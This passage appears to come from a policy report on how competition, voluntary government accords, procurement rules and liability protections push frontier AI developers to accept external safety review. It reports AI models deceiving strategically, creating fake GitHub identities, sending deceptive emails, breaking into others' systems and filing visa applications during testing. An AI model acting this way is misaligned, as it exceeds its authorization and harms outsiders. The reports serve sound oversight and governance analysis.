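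Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will analyze the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Work of this kind may improve safety without giving the public much of a check on OpenAI.

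OpenAI's arrangements are better than Anthropic's in some respects. They bring in more organizations with different methods, and they give Transluce a route to the board's safety committee. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it refused. Refusals are normally hidden, so this reporting may be one of the most useful terms in either program.

Anthropic gave METR deeper access, but the public learned less from it than METR did because METR's November assessment contained redactions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

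### Criticism of OpenAI's program

The press treated the two announcements differently. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that Anthropic could not silence its reviewers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) was more reserved and noted that the company could require redactions. NPR's report on OpenAI's announcement focused on its critics.

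Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. She said such conversations help reviewers find their blind spots. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal staff messages on Slack.

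This is a strong criticism, because a reviewer limited to approved documents and people can check only what the company thought to include. An employee browsing message channels might find a problem that nobody had thought to document.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking important safety claims. OpenAI also presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the government. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and suspects the company is retreating from that stronger commitment to the weaker Accord.

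The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it is a weaker explanation for why Altman promised employee-level access, or why Anthropic could begin offering it about a month after its own pledge. The best evidence of OpenAI's intentions will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce plan to conduct a more complete assessment with broader and deeper access. They have not finalized the details.

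### How much competition changed

OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise in less than two weeks. It took nine weeks to sign agreements, which secured less access than the promise described. One would expect this if developers respond to what outsiders can see. Anyone can see a chief executive's pledge, but far fewer people can tell whether a reviewer has the right permissions, and they find out only if the reviewer is allowed to tell them.

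Even so, OpenAI's terms improved a great deal within a year. In November 2025, OpenAI required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. Its sample contract treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract's own terms as confidential. Apollo Research and Transluce can now describe their terms publicly and write their own conclusions. Transluce still can't publish about internal-only models, a restriction that looks left over from the older policy.

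Competition is only part of the explanation. OpenAI already had a long record of shallower reviews. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists twelve sets of tests on OpenAI's models between August 2024 and July 2026, compared with three for Anthropic, one for Meta, and none for Google or xAI. The embedded pilot grew partly out of OpenAI's relationship with Apollo. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on depth of access, but OpenAI had taken part more regularly in Apollo's pre-release tests.

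Apollo's list also suggests that developers can survive bad publicity from a review. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic still gave Apollo a model to test that September. This is only mild reassurance for a company considering an embedded team, because an unflattering result about a model's behavior may be easier to tolerate than a finding that managers ignored a warning.

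Giving reviewers deep access can bring a developer unwelcome attention. NPR reports that METR's November assessment, which described how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, prompted calls for new regulation and concern about AI systems building their own successors. A rival might conclude that Anthropic gained credibility by being open, or that it gave its critics material they wouldn't otherwise have had.

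The pressure also does not reach some developers. Google and Meta had joined METR's spring pilot but were not part of the September exchange between Amodei and Altman. METR still does not list xAI as a partner. Reputation probably works best on companies that have told employees and the public that safety is central to their mission, because they can be accused of hypocrisy.

### Safety scorecards

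Scorecards are meant to compare leading developers continuously, not only after an incident, by grading them all on the same questions. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. The index relies partly on a survey about whether companies commissioned external tests before releasing a model and, if so, who did the testing and which risks it covered.

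In its answers to a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. This information was useful and in a comparable form, but it described testing OpenAI had already done, since the company had released o3 in April, three months before the survey.

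The 2026 agreements don't show that scorecards changed any developer's conduct. In no case did a company begin or deepen external review after a poor grade without an incident, law or rival's pledge that could also explain the change. The moves toward embedded review came soon after the summer's incidents and Anthropic's pledge, and xAI's absence from METR's list of partners suggests that public grades alone don't persuade a reluctant developer to accept review. Scorecards may still have had an indirect effect by giving journalists and employees a list of what a company lacks.

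The index's questions can also give companies equal credit for very different reviews. A company that gives testers two weeks with a finished model and one that has six reviewers work alongside its staff can both answer yes when asked whether outsiders tested a model before release. The index could put more pressure on developers if its questions covered what access the reviewer requested and what the company refused, which Transluce plans to publish about OpenAI.

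## Government requests that carry no legal penalty

A developer that refuses a government's request risks more than the embarrassment of a bad scorecard. The government can legislate later, give its contracts to a rival, or take longer over an export license. A company can take these risks into account even if officials never threaten any of this. Suppose a developer thinks that refusing a request would add six percentage points to its chance of losing contracts and licenses worth $200 million. The expected cost of refusing is $12 million, the same as if the developer were certain to be fined that amount.

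The US government has shown that it can interrupt a developer's business. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives developers a reason to hesitate before refusing a government request, even when the law allows them to refuse.

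A company that signs a public promise takes on a further risk, because journalists, employees and members of Congress can quote the promise if the company backs out. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies for deceiving consumers, although it would probably have to show that the broken promise misled them.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration secured the first commitments in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised security testing before release, some of it by independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments took part in assessing risks. That August,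 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US institute that later became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute arranged its own access, and late in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

These promises led to tests, some of which found faults that developers then fixed. But the 2023 text didn't specify how much access the independent experts should have or whether anyone would publish their results, so a developer could satisfy it with a short test of a nearly finished model. The Seoul wording was looser still, since a company could comply by explaining that no outsiders took part. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 US agreements didn't provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

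President Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025, and the government later renamed the US AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus toward security. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the institute even though the administration that had requested the testing was gone. This suggests that the companies found the tests useful or wanted good relations with whoever was in office.

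The UK institute shows that a government can get access even when it has very little to threaten developers with. It has no authority over what an American company releases in the United States. Fear of British regulation may play some part, but the developers probably agree mainly because they get free testing by specialists and the credibility of having been examined by a government.

The access can be substantial. In July 2026 the institute tested the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key safety filters turned off. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The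 institute is now adding network controls and real-time monitoring.

The episode shows that a test with the safeguards off can itself harm outsiders, a risk the earlier comparison of gains and losses left out. It also shows that the institute will publicize unflattering behavior by the models it examines. A developer that wanted only a favorable report would have little reason to keep inviting the institute.

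### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that less than two weeks earlier Trump had postponed a ceremony over concerns about a similar policy. The two versions differed mainly in how long the government could examine a model. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. Companies that planned to ignore the request would have had little reason to bargain over the length of the review.

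Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop classified tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development crosses that threshold. The NSA director decides after consulting other officials. A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

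The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30 days come before the partners' early access, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month. The order says that it doesn't authorize any mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.

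In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request, before the agencies had finished designing this process. Officials presented the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia on August 4. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it.

The administration chose not to publish the framework, so its terms are known only through reporting. It reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on the developer's staff.

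Those limits could matter more than the testing because they restrict the model's internal use. A rule that keeps staff from using the model would reduce the risk for up to 30 days, but the company would lose its best research tool while rivals kept theirs. Because the review comes just before launch, staff may already have been using the model for some time.

In other respects the government sees less than an embedded evaluator would. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so officials can learn how dangerous a model is in a hacker's hands but not whether it tries to evade its developer's control. They evaluate one model and don't check whether the company follows its own safety framework. The Congressional Research Service still expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results.

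In return for participating, developers work more closely with the security agencies, help choose who gets early access, and may receive the government's classified assessment of their model. Smaller developers fear that customers will also prefer models the government has examined. According to people familiar with the process, the framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their developers avoid the delay but can't easily obtain the same endorsement. The exclusion also covers many of the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

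Critics have objected to the framework's secrecy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates urged Trump on September 9 to release it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors lighter regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money.

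Secrecy also weakens the pressure on developers. If nobody outside the government knows which models are covered, a company that refuses to submit one has to worry only about how officials will react.

A request from officials may be enough to get developers to agree to review. TechTarget questions whether the process will be voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies, whose purchasing rules could turn a request into a condition of sale. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a lasting system for review. Skadden, another law firm, suggests in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and thinks the framework could become the basis for stronger oversight.

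### The White House Accord

The order did not cover the companies' internal safety practices. Trump took these up on September 29, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a two-page document, with one page taken up by signatures. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

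The signatories committed to four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes the problems they find.

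Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. The signatories include xAI, which had stayed out of METR's spring pilot, and Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell advanced chips in China, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the White House even if no one mentions exports.

Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign the Accord, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both had signed the 2023 commitments. Companies face no penalty for staying out of the Accord, and if it helps the industry avoid a law, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit without having signed.

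Stan also cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the Accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. If so, the request came partly from one of the companies that would have to meet it. That would help explain why so many companies signed and why the terms are so general.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it includes a statement that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. The threat of legislation is weak for now. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, and a bill for mandatory reviews failed to advance on the day of the signing.

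The people involved disagreed about what should come next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the Accord as an achievement, while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same phrase. Amodei wants binding rules, so the Accord is useful to him if it leads to them. A company that wants to avoid such rules can value the Accord as a way to prevent them.

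The administration soon gave the Accord some institutional support. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that on October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to be led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson. On the day of the signing, Trump had left the FTC out when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Ferguson's appointment gives a leading role to the head of an agency that can investigate companies for misleading the public.

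After one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications during testing, the task force, which did not yet have a charter, told companies to report such behavior and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", but they announced no new rules or penalties.

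Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15 and then had 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. Another of the leaders, defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to report hacks and other problems early.

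### The deadlines of December 3

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the signatories and they agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, which remain voluntary. SpaceX now represents xAI, which it owns.

| Commitment in the Accord | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 | How strict the minimum is, and whether it is the same for every company |
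| Internal monitoring team | Form it by December 31, 2026 | The team's size and its power to stop a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | The auditor's qualifications, access, standard and right to publish, and the date by which the work must end |
| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance | Whether the committee will have an auditor's report to read |

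The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee may first meet only a month after the auditor starts, while even the lightest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels takes a few weeks to a few months. The committee may therefore have to rely mostly on the company's own staff at that meeting. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

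As the terms stand, a company could meet the commitment by paying a firm to read its policies for two weeks, and it wouldn't have to publish anything.

Professional auditors have made the same complaint. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai imagines a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to examine only some of them and then issues a favorable report. Customers might take the report as approval of the whole system. Desai would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside checks on auditors' work.

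Schellman sells this kind of assessment, as the article acknowledges. A second auditor, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, asks for similar rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and says they would protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors. Both firms would gain if the government required accreditation, especially the kind they already hold. METR and Apollo Research know more about how models misbehave but might not qualify under rules written for accountants and security assessors.

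The criticism is correct regardless of who makes it. Dranove and Jin's example of lenient vehicle inspectors shows why a company that chooses its own examiner may choose a forgiving one. The commercial interest matters more in judging the remedy. A rule that auditors disclose their ties to a developer would cost little and favor nobody in particular, but a rule that only accredited firms may do the work could keep out some of the best reviewers. Desai concedes part of this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

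### Promises without enforcement

The best argument for the December deadlines is that they make a refusal visible. Before, each company gave a different kind of answer when asked whether it accepted external review. From January 1, 2027, anyone can ask all six companies to name their auditor. A company without one will have broken a promise it made four weeks earlier, and its competitors may be able to show that they kept theirs.

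If the task force keeps to its 120-day schedule, it will also know which companies missed the January deadlines before it settles its approach in February. A developer that wants the government to keep relying on voluntary promises therefore has a reason to meet them, and to hope that other developers do too.

But these requests have no enforcement mechanism. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. Companies may also doubt that officials want to punish them. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models, which suggests little interest in demanding deep access.

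The earlier commitments give some support to both sides. They helped produce government tests that continued under a new president, but they let developers decide how deep those tests went, and coverage stayed uneven. OpenAI's embedded pilots followed a similar pattern and fell short of Altman's pledge. The December deadlines will probably lead most signatories to hire an auditor, because a missing one is easy to notice, but they put much less pressure on companies to let the auditor see anything embarrassing.

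None of the deadlines had arrived by December 6, and the Reuters report named no auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside reviewers, and OpenAI counts its embedded pilots toward the Accord, so another announcement from either would be weak evidence of the Accord's influence. Google and Meta have also accepted outside reviews, though not on a fixed schedule. xAI is the clearest test because public comparison with its rivals apparently had not changed its behavior. If xAI hires a capable auditor and gives it real access, the Accord will have influenced the company.

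## Conditions in government contracts

A government can also use its purchasing to press developers to accept external safety review. An agency can bar developers without a recent review from bidding on a contract. Or it can require in the contract that the winner admit reviewers during the work, and reserve the right to cancel if the winner doesn't. In principle, a developer that refuses review breaks no law and loses only the sale.

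If a contract asks only for "an independent assessment", a developer may choose a shallow review. A stronger clause would specify who qualifies as a reviewer and the minimum they must be able to examine, and would apply again to each new model.

### FedRAMP as a precedent

The US government has bought cloud computing on similar terms since the early 2010s. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a cloud service generally needs a security authorization before agencies can put federal data on it.

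The company first documents how its service meets the government's list of security controls, which is longest for services where a breach would do the most harm. An accredited private assessor, usually chosen and paid by the company, then tests the service and writes a report. Traditionally, an official at an agency that wants the service reads the report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The FedRAMP office at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, checks the file and lists the service for other agencies. The company must then keep reporting on its security, and an assessor returns every year.

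The process has often taken a year or more and cost from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million. In 2025 GSA began testing a faster route that relies more on automated checks.

Companies accept the expense because other agencies can reuse the authorization. By law, a second agency should presume that the existing assessment is adequate, although it can ask for more if it shows a need. Suppose an authorization costs $2 million and each agency brings the company $500,000 in profit before that cost. The company needs five agencies to come out ahead. If every agency insisted on its own $2 million assessment, the company would lose $1.5 million on each, so it wouldn't sell to any of them.

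Anthropic has gone through this kind of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude received FedRAMP authorization at the highest level in June 2025. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

FedRAMP would need changes before it could cover AI safety. Its assessors check things like who can log in and how quickly the company fixes security flaws, so they could pass a well-protected service whose model misleads its users. They also work from a detailed list of controls, and nobody has an equally settled list for AI safety. A developer may also have replaced its model by the time a year-long assessment ends. In an AI version, the government could authorize the developer's safety practices once, then require a shorter check of each new model.

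FedRAMP lets a company choose its own assessor, so the company can look for a lenient one. Requiring assessors to be accredited limits this, and so does leaving the authorization decision to an agency that will be harmed if the service fails.

### What the purchasing rules require

Under federal rules on buying AI, agencies mostly ask vendors for documents. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it. Agencies must test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's rights or safety, before using them.

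A third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It directs agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies judge this largely from the vendor's documentation, such as its rules for users and its summaries of how a model works. They should not ask for sensitive technical data such as model weights, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

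The same article quotes OMB's warning that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to share information. This is a problem for any purchasing condition, because the agency's contract is with the reseller, not with the developer that holds the evidence. The Pentagon, for example, got Claude through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

GSA has proposed a standard contract clause for AI. Its draft of March 6, 2026 would have taken precedence over a seller's commercial terms (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). GSA postponed that draft and published a narrower version on June 17. The new version drops a license for the government to use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and lets vendors keep trade secrets out of their documentation (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It covers data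 protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). The clause was still a proposal on July 20 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

California's purchasing guidelines, which followed a 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom, require bidders to disclose generative AI in the products they offer. State staff then assess the risks.

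These rules rely on vendors' documents and agencies' own checks, and don't require developers to open their models and safety practices to an independent reviewer. The OMB memoranda also predate Executive Order 14409, so they don't make early government access under that order a condition of sale.

Before the Pentagon approved a new Claude model for operational use, its staff and outside cloud companies tested the model's security and its responses to realistic tasks. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. The Pentagon secured this external review through a purchase, but the review covers only the finished model and is meant to show whether the model suits military work.

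### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't address the surveillance AI makes possible. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

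The two bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts and had no technical means to enforce the bans or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March. Congress had created the power to make such designations to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through suppliers.

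Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

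An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC story in Prensa Libre,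 *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

The dispute concerned how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic had not refused to let anyone examine the model. But the dispute shows that a buyer can use its purchasing power to demand fewer safeguards as well as more. A developer that depends on government sales could end up opening its models to inspectors under one official, then removing restrictions under the next.

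Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military relies on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses. That gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it could do and which Anthropic had offered to make easier. It is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

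Anthropic has told the appeals court that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon might use the same threat to demand outside review, which would make refusing much more damaging for developers. But developers may be less willing to spend 18 months on vetting if officials can cancel the benefit within a week.

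### How strong the pressure is

Direct government contracts are small compared with the leading developers' sales. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion annual revenue rate that Anthropic reported in February 2026. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling in 2025. For Google's parent company, which takes in roughly $400 billion a year, $100 million is about 0.025%. Civilian agencies paid even less, since Anthropic and OpenAI offered their products to these agencies for $1 in 2025.

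But a developer deciding whether to accept review should compare the value of the contract with the cost of the review. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. Even if only a tenth of the $100 million were profit, that profit could pay for several such audits a year.

Delay could reverse this incentive. At $14 billion a year, two weeks of revenue is about $540 million. If waiting two weeks for a reviewer cost the developer a fifth of that, or $108 million, it would lose more than the contract could bring in over a year. An agency could avoid this by letting the developer release the model to other customers during the review.

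The pressure is much stronger when it extends to companies that sell to the government. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the Pentagon agreement's maximum annual revenue. Anthropic made the estimate while seeking court protection, so it may be high, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government hadn't rebutted it. More than a hundred business customers had also contacted the company with concerns.

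A rule that contractors may use only reviewed models in government work would put far more pressure on developers than a clause in their own government contracts. It would also be narrower than Hegseth's order, which covered contractors' private business too.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A purchasing condition works only if the agency can do without a developer that refuses, and few companies make frontier models. Replacing one can be hard, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reports that the Pentagon had meant to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but took about two months longer because so many systems used Claude. One was Maven, an intelligence platform run by Palantir. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon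 has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though Palantir has an interest in reassuring its customers.

The Pentagon managed the change in about eight months because other developers were willing to be its suppliers. An agency that required outside review would also need at least one capable developer to accept that condition. That seems achievable, since Anthropic and OpenAI already have reviewers in their offices.

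A review requirement would be harder to enforce if the developer that refused had a much better model than anyone else, because an agency that badly wanted that model would be tempted to waive the review. Even after the designation, the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use the company's new Mythos model, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

### Changes of policy

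Purchasing conditions can also disappear when the government changes. OMB's memoranda of April 2025 replaced the previous administration's (Department of Energy letter, 2026). The earlier memorandum on buying AI had lasted only about six months. Anthropic's experience suggests that policy can reverse even without an election. The administration that blacklisted the company in 2026 had authorized Claude for sensitive work the year before.

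FedRAMP has lasted much longer, through several changes of president. Congress wrote it into law in 2022, when many agencies already relied on its authorizations and many companies had paid for them. Conditions on AI review would probably last longer if Congress enacted them and agencies could share the results. States could also keep their own conditions when federal policy changes, although a single state usually has less business to offer.

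## Legal protection in exchange for review

A government that buys little from AI developers can instead offer them protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting external safety review. A developer that accepts becomes harder to sue, or owes less if it loses. Review is voluntary, and a developer that refuses faces the same legal risk as before. California and Connecticut passed laws of this kind in 2026, but neither protects developers nearly as much as the idea's supporters first proposed.

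### Negligence and the grades of protection

People who are accidentally harmed by a company often sue it for negligence. To win, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care (the care a sensible company would have taken in its position) and that this failure caused the injury. Courts have decided few such cases about frontier models, so a developer can't be sure which precautions would satisfy a jury.

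A legislature can reduce that risk slightly or remove it altogether. The table ranks five kinds of protection, using invented numbers for a developer that faces a $500 million lawsuit and has a 10% chance of losing. Without protection, its expected loss is $50 million.

| Protection | What happens in court | Chance of losing | Damages if it loses | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence a court may consider | The jury can weigh the review along with everything else | 9% | $500 million | $5 million |
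| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the plaintiff shows otherwise | 7% | $500 million | $15 million |
| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves the model was certified, even if it was careless | 2% | $500 million | $40 million |
| Cap on damages | The developer can still lose, but owes no more than a fixed sum | 10% | $80 million | $42 million |
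| Full immunity | The court dismisses the case | 0% | None | $50 million |

In most rows, the value is the reduction in the chance of losing, multiplied by the damages. A cap lowers the damages without changing the chance of losing, so its rank depends on how high the legislature sets it. A cap of $400 million would be worth only $10 million, less than the presumption.

In the earlier example, the developer preferred a full review to a shallow one only if the extra reward exceeded $20 million. The two weakest protections are worth less than that, but the other three would be enough, provided that a shallow review didn't qualify for them.

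If the plaintiff's case is weak and the developer has only a 1% chance of losing, every value in the table falls by nine-tenths, and full immunity is worth just $5 million. Legal protection can't be worth more to a developer than the damages it expected to pay, so it gives developers little reason to consent to review where lawsuits are unlikely to succeed.

Offering legal protection in exchange for review probably steers review toward everyday harms. A family that has a record of a chatbot's conversations with a relative can point to what the chatbot wrote. The victims of a cyberattack may struggle to prove that an AI model made the difference, especially if the attacker used many tools. A catastrophe could also lead to damages larger than the developer's assets, and protection against the amount it could never pay is worth nothing to it.

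### The IVO model

Most proposals to trade legal protection for review rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits the idea to Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Dean Ball, a policy writer. Hadfield developed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Ball proposed a version called "private governance" and compared it to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into a model bill.

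The state first chooses the outcomes it wants, for example that a model should rarely help an amateur break into a computer network. Private organizations then apply for a license and explain how they would measure those outcomes. The state licenses those it considers competent and independent, and can later withdraw a license. A developer hires a licensed organization and gives it access to a model. If the model passes, the organization certifies it and keeps checking it as it changes. If someone sues over a harm that the certification covers, the developer can use the certification in court.

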